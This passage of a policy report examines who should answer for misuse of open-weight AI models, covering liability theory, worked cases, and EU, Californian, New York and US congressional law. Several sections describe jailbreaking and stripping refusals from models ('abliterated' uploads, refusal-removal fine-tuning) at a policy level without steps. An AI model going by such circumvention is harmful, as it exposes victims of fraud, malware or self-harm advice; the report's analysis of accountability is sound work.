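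Critics of SB 1047 also feared that liability would end open release. Ng objected that the bill might make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage, a risk no developer can rule out. The lobby group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who warned of "indefinite liability" for other people's hostile retraining. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that if victims regularly won cases against the makers of general-purpose tools, only the richest companies could afford to develop AI. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that broad liability waivers have been essential to the success of open-source software, for both lone programmers and giant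 companies.

Supporters thought much of this was exaggerated. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The supporters' explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* pointed out that developers could still publish weights if they tested the model and reached a reasonable judgment about its safety.

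But Askonas's complaint had some basis. Under the version of 16 May 2024, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, which otherwise criticises false claims about the bill. The research company Answer.AI argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that a version that did cover them would block large open-source models entirely. The bill was vetoed, so these predictions were never tested.

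Ng's comparison works well for most misuse, but less well for the most dangerous kinds. A manufacturer can't make a motor that works in a dialysis machine but not in a bomb. Whoever releases a model can make that kind of distinction, at least to a limited extent, by leaving some dangerous knowledge out of the training data, as EleutherAI did with risky biology. Some harms also don't depend on context. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of sexual images of children, which no deployer could have a good reason to generate.

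Releasing a model for free doesn't settle who is responsible for its misuse either. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that special treatment for open-source AI relies on a discredited theory of charitable immunity, under which charities did not have to pay for harm they caused. A soup kitchen that poisons its guests isn't excused because the food was free. Liability waivers also bind only the people who accept the model's licence, so they don't cover a fraud victim who never accepted it.

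### The case for the releaser

Only the developer can decide what goes into the training data. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A deployer who receives a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen can screen its answers but can't easily remove that knowledge.

Only the developer decides whether to publish a model, and it can't take the decision back. Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, accepts that once a developer publishes a sufficiently dangerous model, nobody may get another real chance to control it. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision to publish currently rests on the developer's judgment alone, with no shared standard.

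Releasers can't easily claim to be surprised by misuse, either. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss to find out what an attacker could do with it, much as if Ng's motor manufacturer had built a bomb to test its motor. OpenAI therefore can't say that it never considered misuse. Its defence of the release was roughly that the altered model was no more dangerous than models already available.

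Making deployers solely responsible would also leave much of the work undone. *Mapping AI Policy* warns that rules aimed downstream can shift the work to parties that lack the resources or incentive to do it well. A garden shop is unlikely to have anyone who can write a thousand adversarial prompts and judge the answers. A malicious user won't install a classifier, and may be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay damages, in which case the victim bears the whole loss unless somebody else pays.

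Some lawyers therefore favour strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. LawAI's commentary on SB 1047 argues that developers who don't have to pay for harm impose their risks on everyone else. By this reasoning, a system that does more good than harm should still be profitable to build after the developer has paid for the harm.

In a 2025 blog post for LawAI, Gabriel Weil explains why ordinary negligence law might not be enough. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the driver should have bought a lighter car that would have done less damage. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. A company could then take every customary precaution, release a dangerous model and owe nothing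 for the harm that followed. Strict liability would make the company pay for that harm, so it would have to weigh the risk when deciding whether to release the model.

This argument works less well for a model the developer gives away. Suppose an open-weight model is worth $100 million to its users, causes $20 million of harm through misuse and earns its developer $5 million. Society gains $80 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer loses $15 million, so it would probably keep the weights private. A company selling access to the same model could collect more of the $100 million and pay for the harm out of that. Strict liability could therefore prevent open releases that do far more good than harm. How often this would happen depends on how much developers earn indirectly from open releases, for example by hosting the models themselves, as Moonshot does.

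Liability also works only against companies that a court can reach. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and an American victim might struggle to collect damages from their developers. If American releasers stopped publishing, deployers could switch to Chinese models.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join an oversight scheme be protected from claims for damages over users' misuse, though not over harm from the developers' own use of their models. Under a weaker version, developers would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Either version would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny. But full protection would leave some victims with nobody to claim from,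 so it makes sense only if the oversight prevents a good deal of harm.

### The problem of many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold people to account. She described a problem of "many hands". In a company, no single person makes all the decisions about a program. Several teams write different parts of it, and it relies on other companies' software and on hardware that may also fail. Blame normally requires a faulty action that caused the harm, which can be hard to find among so many contributors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning.

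Cooper and colleagues argue that pre-trained models worsen the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed. Creators design these models for general use, other people adapt them to particular jobs, and harm can come from a mismatch between the design and the use. Creators may be partly to blame if they didn't make the intended uses clear. Many people also build the model itself, so responsibility is hard to divide even among its creators. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries.

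Model cards pass information from upstream to downstream parties, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that they can't allocate responsibility between them. It proposes a safety card that records each version's parent model, the source of its safety training and its safety test results. A careful deployer could then at least see whether a modifier had weakened the model's refusals.

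More than one party can be responsible for the same misuse. If a releaser ignores a known weakness and a deployer leaves out the filter, both have been careless, and neither is excused by the other's carelessness. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of reused models as technically difficult but possible. Logs would help, and a deployer who keeps none makes it harder for everyone else to show what happened.

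Nissenbaum also complained that developers dismissed faults as "bugs", as though they were a natural hazard. Cooper and colleagues observe that this excuse weakens over time, because errors that once seemed inevitable start to look negligent when better tools exist. Nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak, but that is a poor excuse for releasing a model that can be jailbroken with a prompt people had already posted online for its predecessor, as happened with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

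### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else was more to blame. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible. If either a $10 lock or a $500 guard would have prevented a $1,000 theft, the person who could have fitted the lock should bear the loss.

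*Mapping AI Policy* applies this principle to AI and describes it as useful but hard to apply precisely. If a person acts on false medical information from a chatbot, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, and the person could have checked. Reasonable people will disagree about which precaution would have cost the least. For deliberate misuse, the guide suggests that the principle may place responsibility on the user, who chooses to do harm. For material that is harmful in any context, it suggests joint and several liability across the chain, which would let the victim collect the full amount from any responsible party. That party could then try to recover the others' shares. This helps the victim when the main culprit has no money.

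The party that can take a precaution at the lowest cost may differ from one precaution to the next. Suppose 1,000 shops each spend $3,000 choosing and testing a classifier for the same model, for a total of $3 million. If the releaser did that work once for $200,000 and each shop spent $200 on installation, the total would be $400,000. The releaser can do the testing at the lowest cost, but only the shops can install the classifier.

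Companies can sometimes correct a bad allocation of liability by bargaining. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that a contract between an upstream and a downstream developer can change which of them bears the risk of liability. A bank buying access to a closed model might negotiate such a contract. Someone who downloads open weights normally accepts a standard licence without speaking to the releaser, so the law's initial allocation of liability matters more for open models.

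### A shop's unprotected chatbot

Suppose the garden shop rents an open-weight model from a host that leaves filtering to its customers, and the shop adds no filter. A fraudster pastes in a jailbreak from social media, gets convincing fake bank messages and uses them to empty a pensioner's account.

| Party | What it could have done | Cost | What it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Not committed the fraud | Nothing | The whole plan |
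| Shop | Installed a classifier and kept logs | A small guard model, some testing and a few annoyed customers | That strangers would use the chat, but perhaps not what a jailbreak is |
| Host | Filtered by default | Little per customer | How attackers behave across many products |
| Releaser | Trained against known jailbreaks and published tested filter settings | One round of work for all deployers | How easily the model gives way |

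The fraudster deserves most of the blame but may never pay damages. Of the other parties, the shop could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because filters are best at catching stock jailbreaks. Buytaert compares the layers of AI regulation to the rules on drink-driving. Drivers must obey an alcohol limit, but in many American states a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A shop with no filter and no logs is like a bar whose staff never check whether customers are drunk.

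The shop's share of the responsibility should depend on what the releaser and the host gave it. If the releaser had supplied a tested filter, or the host had switched one on by default, a shop that turned it off would have little excuse. If the releaser had written only, in the model card, that some developers might need additional safeguards, a small shop could reasonably complain that nobody had told it what to install. The host and the releaser, who know much more about attacks, would then bear more of the responsibility for the missing filter.

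The shop's filter might not have saved the pensioner, since the fraudster could have tried another chatbot or written the messages by hand. It would probably have made a real difference if the user had been a distressed teenager whom the chatbot gave dangerous advice about self-harm, because a teenager in that state is much less likely to download a model and run it privately.

### A published version without refusals

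In another case, a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and uploads the modified model to a public site. A stranger downloads it and uses it to write malware that shuts down a clinic.

The hobbyist could easily have kept the altered copy private. They knew the model no longer refused requests, but not who would download it or why. Some people would have wanted it for fiction or security research. This makes the hobbyist less culpable than someone who advertises a model for crime, but they still chose to remove a safeguard for everyone, including people who couldn't have removed it themselves.

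The site that hosts the files could also have acted. In a talk called *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described finding about 7,000 models without safeguards by searching Hugging Face for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated" (a term for models altered to stop them refusing requests). Labelled models are therefore easy to find, but it is harder to decide which to remove, and uploaders would respond to a ban by dropping the labels. The site could instead require identification for downloads of the most capable altered models, which would inconvenience researchers less than a ban. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage hosting sites to adopt guidance for the developers who use them.

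The original releaser couldn't have stopped the hobbyist once the weights were public. But it could have predicted that someone would upload a version with the refusals removed, because people have done this to almost every popular open model. It could also have reduced the model's hacking ability before release, though that would have made the model less useful to defenders and ordinary programmers. It seems right that the hobbyist should answer for removing the refusals and the releaser, if anyone, for the underlying abilities. One draft of SB 1047 did not make this distinction and left all liability with the original developer, however much others had changed the model.

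The hobbyist's upload may have made no difference by itself, because thousands of similar models were already available. But if none of those models had been published, the stranger would have needed the skill and the few hundred to few thousand dollars it takes to remove the refusals. Comparing each upload only with what is already online would excuse everyone who contributed to the supply, even though together they made misuse easier. Anyone who defends a release by pointing to its marginal risk has the same problem.

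### An attacker with the original weights

In the last case, there is no deployer. An attacker downloads the original weights, runs them on private or rented hardware, and gets past the model's refusals with adversarial prompts.

The attacker is again the most to blame and the hardest to reach. Tse and colleagues point out that hosted services can attach watermarks or other labels to their models' output, but people who run the weights themselves can omit or remove them. Investigators may therefore never learn which model the attacker used. A rule that made the releaser pay would often fail too, because the victim would first have to show whose model it was.

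Apart from the attacker, the releaser had the clearest chance to prevent the harm. It could have filtered the training data, waited until defenders were ready, or kept the weights private. EleutherAI found that, for biology, running the data filter itself can take little compute. Keeping the weights private has a much bigger downside because every honest user loses the model, and it prevents nothing if the attacker can download a similar one. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

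Someone outside the AI industry may be able to take the cheapest precaution. *Mapping AI Policy* recommends strengthening defences where possible, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes as armouring the sheep instead of defanging the wolves. For example, a clinic can install security updates. Özcan and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA more rigorously, which could stop an attacker who has good instructions but still needs the material. Such measures also protect against attackers who use no AI. But clinics and DNA companies pay for them and may have gained nothing from the model's release, so there is a good argument for making whoever released it contribute.

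The size of the harm matters. If the attacker writes phishing messages, making the releaser answer for not keeping the weights private would impose a very large burden to prevent ordinary fraud. If the attacker makes a biological weapon, a later lawsuit would be nearly useless, because the dead can't be compensated and few companies could pay for a pandemic. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that rules which act before the harm are more valuable when the harm is irreversible. For such dangers, requiring releasers to test models before release and hold back any that fail would be more useful than a right to sue afterwards.

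### Facts and fairness

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, such as how much risk open models add. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model made mass-casualty harm much easier, though he thought it only a matter of time. The same month, according to Hedlin, UK AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. *Beyond the Binary* cautions that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe. People who expect a dangerous model soon will ask more of releasers than people who think the danger is remote.

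The value of openness is also uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. It relies partly on estimates for older kinds of openness, including one that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. AI models may differ, because few people have the means to train one or inspect what it has learned. No one knows how many of those who release models would stop if they faced liability. Many of the confident predictions come from investors and lobby groups that would lose money from liability.

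The companies in this debate agree on more than their public dispute suggests. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Buytaert notes that Amodei also supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In an open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies and organisations acknowledge the risks but ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. The two sides differ mainly over how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts, which depends partly on facts and partly on who should bear the harm if the government is wrong.

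Calabresi's principle can't settle who should bear the loss, because the cheapest way to avoid a harm isn't always a fair one. The pensioner might have avoided the fraud at no cost by phoning the bank, yet few people would say that the pensioner should therefore bear the loss while the shop and the releaser pay nothing. Someone who believes that those who choose to create a risk should pay for it will want the releaser to contribute even if it was careful. Someone who thinks only careless people owe compensation will leave the loss with the victim whenever everyone but the fraudster took reasonable care. These two people could agree on every attack success rate and cost in these examples and still disagree about who should pay.

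## What does the law ask of releasers and downstream developers?

Neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires a company offering an open-weight model to the public to put a classifier around it. European law comes closer. The EU's AI Act makes the releasers of the largest models test them against adversarial prompts and reduce the risks they find. From 9 December 2026, a revised directive also makes companies pay for injuries that their defective software causes, even if they were careful. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and Congress is considering several bills.

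### What the AI Act exempts open models from

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with about a billion parameters typically take that much computation to train, so the rules cover nearly all the open-weight chat models in earlier sections.

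An organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider under the Act. For an open-weight model, this is usually the releaser, even if the releaser is based outside the EU. Offering the model for download counts as putting it on the market.

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
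|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test adversarially, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

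To get the exemption, a releaser has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The releaser also can't charge for the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, charging includes requiring payment only for commercial use, and collecting personal data in return for access unless the data is used only for security.

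The exemption removes a duty to inform deployers. A company that builds on an exempt model therefore has no right under the Act to information about the model's capabilities and limits, though it needs that information to choose safeguards.

A releaser loses the exemption if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The releaser must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, and can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

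A popular open model can fall below the threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 7.6 billion chip-seconds, to train its larger gpt-oss model. A data-centre chip of that generation performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most developers use for training, so the total is below 7.6 × 10^24 operations. This rough estimate leaves out other computing that may count, such as generating training data. But it suggests that a model can be widely used, and easy to strip of its refusals, without automatically coming under the stricter rules.

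### What the code of practice expects

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to use safety measures that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model.

That is a demanding standard for open weights, since nobody has shown how to make refusals survive determined fine-tuning. Some of the code's examples of safety measures do suit an open release. A releaser can filter the training data, hold the weights back at first, or give other companies tools for reducing the risks. Publishing a tested classifier with the model would fit the last example. The code also lists filtering inputs and outputs, but a releaser can do that only on its own service.

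The code also expects signatories to protect the weights from theft, but only until they publish them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a model doesn't normally take on the duties of its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold based on computing. If C is the amount of computing that went into training the original model, a modifier becomes a provider when:

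computing used for the modification > C / 3

For a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold is 3 × 10^24. Few downstream developers will come near that, and those who exceed it have to document only their changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

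A developer who modifies a model may not know how much computing the original took. The law firm Freshfields explains that a developer who can't estimate the figure should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other. A releaser that discloses little can therefore make its downstream developers more likely to become providers.

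The threshold is a poor guide to safety. Removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that a hobbyist who does it and uploads the result will almost never reach a third of the computing used to train the original. According to Freshfields, the Commission's underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One could argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model does affect its systemic risk, even though the change would almost always fall below the threshold.

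The original releaser keeps its duties when another company builds its model into a product. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one exception, for releasers that explicitly exclude the EU market. If another company puts such a model into a European product anyway, that company takes on the model duties.

A releaser of a systemic-risk model also has to assess risks that may come from the model's use. A serious assessment would have to consider altered versions before release, but the Act's rules on models don't clearly require the releaser to answer for each altered version afterwards.

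### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

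The Commission's AI Office has started to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a separate complaints channel for downstream companies. A deployer can use it to report a provider whose documentation or cybersecurity falls short, although a releaser with the open-source exemption may not owe the deployer any documentation.

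These powers work less well on open weights than on a hosted service, because an order to stop offering a model doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A fine may also be hard to collect from a foreign company with no assets in Europe.

National authorities, which supervise most products built on the models, are behind schedule. 高 notes that only eight EU countries had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

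### A ban that depends on safeguards

One new European rule makes safeguards a condition of offering a product. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban when it amended the Act in July. The highest penalty is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

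The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classifiers. A provider doesn't have to use all of them, but its measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of misuse.

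Before the amendment passed, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source developers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable for jailbreaks. Lawmakers adopted this position only in part. A provider must plan for foreseeable ways to get around its safeguards without significant technical modification. These would include many adversarial prompts but probably not extensive retraining. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the recital gives open-source release as an example.

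The ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, so it doesn't require a classifier for a text chatbot that might help with fraud or weapons. But it shows that lawmakers can require safeguards without naming a particular tool.

The AI Act uses "deployer" differently from earlier sections of this report. A company that builds a chatbot and offers it under its own name, which those sections call a deployer, is the provider of an AI system under the Act. The Act's "deployer" is whoever uses the system in their work, and the new ban applies to them only if they use it to make the forbidden material.

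### Liability for defective products

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide by an Austrian software developer, argues that product liability may matter more than the AI Act for small software companies. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Some are late, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally creates rights between private parties only through national law, so Austrian victims may have to rely on older rules for a while.

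The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces one from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after the deadline. A chatbot launched in 2027 comes under them even if it uses weights published in 2025, although the weights themselves stay under the old rules.

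**What victims can claim for.** The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the pensioner whose account a fraudster emptied with the help of a garden shop's chatbot would have no claim under it against the shop or the releaser. A clinic couldn't claim for its own losses from malware, but a patient injured because of the resulting shutdown might.

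Victims of fraud still have whatever rights their national law gives them. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided over the idea in October.

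The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives away weights and sells hosted access to the same model, as Moonshot does. According to the recitals, uploading software to an open repository counts as supplying it to the market only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, but a free product can be part of a business. A court could reasonably decide that free weights are commercial if they attract paying customers.

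It is also unclear whether weights published without the training code count as open-source software, because the recital describes software whose source code is openly shared. The releasers with the most at stake are therefore the least able to rely on the exemption.

The exemption doesn't protect a company that builds the free software into its own product. If a model released non-commercially makes a commercial chatbot defective, the chatbot's maker, not the model's, is liable for the resulting injuries. If the model was released commercially, was defective, and made the chatbot defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

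A missing classifier makes a product defective if, without it, the product lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, and the needs of its intended users. A children's chatbot that fails against a jailbreak from social media seems more likely to be defective than a research tool that takes an expert a week to jailbreak.

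According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a releaser that would otherwise be liable can't avoid liability just by advising developers in its model card to add a classifier. Companies also can't use a licence or contract to limit what they owe the victim.

If a product defect and a third party's act, such as misuse, together cause an injury, the company's liability to the victim is not reduced. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. A jailbreak looks similar, but the victim still has to show that weak resistance to jailbreaks was a defect. Courts may disagree about how much resistance the public can expect, since no model resists every attack.

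The directive makes this easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect was likely. Companies can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but open models' vulnerability to known jailbreaks is well documented.

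**Who answers for a modified version.** A person who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee
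- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk

This test tracks risk much more closely than the AI Act's computing threshold does, because removing a model's refusals takes little computing but clearly increases the risk. But the condition about foresight could produce an odd result. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before release, so a modifier who did the same might argue that OpenAI had foreseen the change and that it was therefore not substantial.

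A hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free, with no commercial purpose, would probably fall outside the directive. The original releaser could also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the model on the market. A person injured by an attacker using the altered copy might then have a claim only against the attacker.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. gpt-oss used less than a tenth of California's threshold, by the rough estimate above. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when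 they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making the model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts. A developer has to include later fine-tuning as well as the original training when calculating whether a model passes the threshold. A large company that retrained another company's frontier model might therefore have duties of its own, while most start-ups would fall below the revenue limit.

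New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Reports will probably be less complete for open models because their releasers can't monitor most use.

Neither law makes a releaser compensate people harmed by a modified version of its model, so a victim would have to sue under ordinary injury law. The state can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks the reporting and transparency rules, but a releaser that follows them can publish a model that is easy to jailbreak.

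### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration argues that such lawsuits work better than new rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it is unclear how well they would work when an AI agent causes the harm. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for a program acting by itself. Courts would also have to decide whether to blame the company that built the model or the business that used it.

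*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. People who operate AI agents would also face criminal and civil liability for hacking. For an open-weight model, a court would have to decide whether a limit is reasonable if it can be easily removed. If the court decided it wasn't, the releaser could be liable for what modified versions do; otherwise, the releaser could blame whoever removed the limit.

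Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A releaser could then no longer defend itself by describing its safety tests. Its best remaining argument might be that a modified model is no longer its product, so the treatment of modified versions would matter a great deal to anyone publishing weights.

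*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September plan that Senate negotiators have discussed. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. A power to block a release suits open weights better than a power to order changes later. Under such a law, the government would need to account for modified versions by testing a copy with the refusals removed before the model is published.

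The SAFE AI Act draft and the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are also before Congress. None of these proposals is law, so a releaser has no new federal duty to answer for modified versions.

### A Chinese model in a European product

Suppose a European company downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese releaser and fine-tunes it on school textbooks. In January 2027 it launches a homework chatbot for teenagers under its own name, in a country that has put the new directive into law. The fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, but the company doesn't retest them or install a classifier. A distressed 15-year-old pastes in a jailbreak, gets dangerous advice about self-harm and is badly injured.

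**The company is probably not the model's provider.** Suppose the original training took 6 × 10^24 operations, which makes the threshold 2 × 10^24. The company used 2,000 chip-hours, which at 10^15 operations a second per chip is at most 7.2 × 10^21 operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. If the releaser hadn't disclosed its training figures and the company couldn't estimate them, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22. The company would still be below it, but a fine-tuning run five times as long could exceed it.

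The Chinese releaser remains the model's provider under the AI Act. The model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the releaser may qualify for the open-source exemption and not have to give the company documentation.

**The company has to tell users that they are talking to an AI and mark the chatbot's output in a form that machines can detect.** The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems probably don't apply, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk education tools as ones that can affect access to education, for example by scoring exams. Even for such tools, the rules don't start until December 2027. The company could therefore comply with the Act without having a classifier.

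**The company is the most likely to have to pay**, because it is the chatbot's manufacturer under the product liability rules. The teenager's lawyers would argue that a product for this age group should withstand a jailbreak circulating on social media. The court could order the company to disclose its tests, and the fact that it ran none after fine-tuning would count against it. The company might reply that the teenager deliberately got around the safeguards. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but it also has to consider how children foreseeably behave.

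A classifier might have prevented the injury. Evidence that the company had chosen, tested and monitored one would also have made it harder to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public could expect, though the company could still have lost.

**The releaser may owe nothing.** If it published the model outside any commercial activity, the open-source exemption could protect it. If the release was commercial, the teenager could try to claim from the releaser as the maker of a defective component. The releaser would answer that the company's fine-tuning and missing classifier caused the defect. Even if the teenager won, collecting the money in China might be hard. The company would face similar difficulties if it paid the teenager and then tried to recover a share from the releaser.

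Chinese rules on AI services are unlikely to help. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They could apply to the releaser's own chatbot there, but not to a European company's product for European teenagers.
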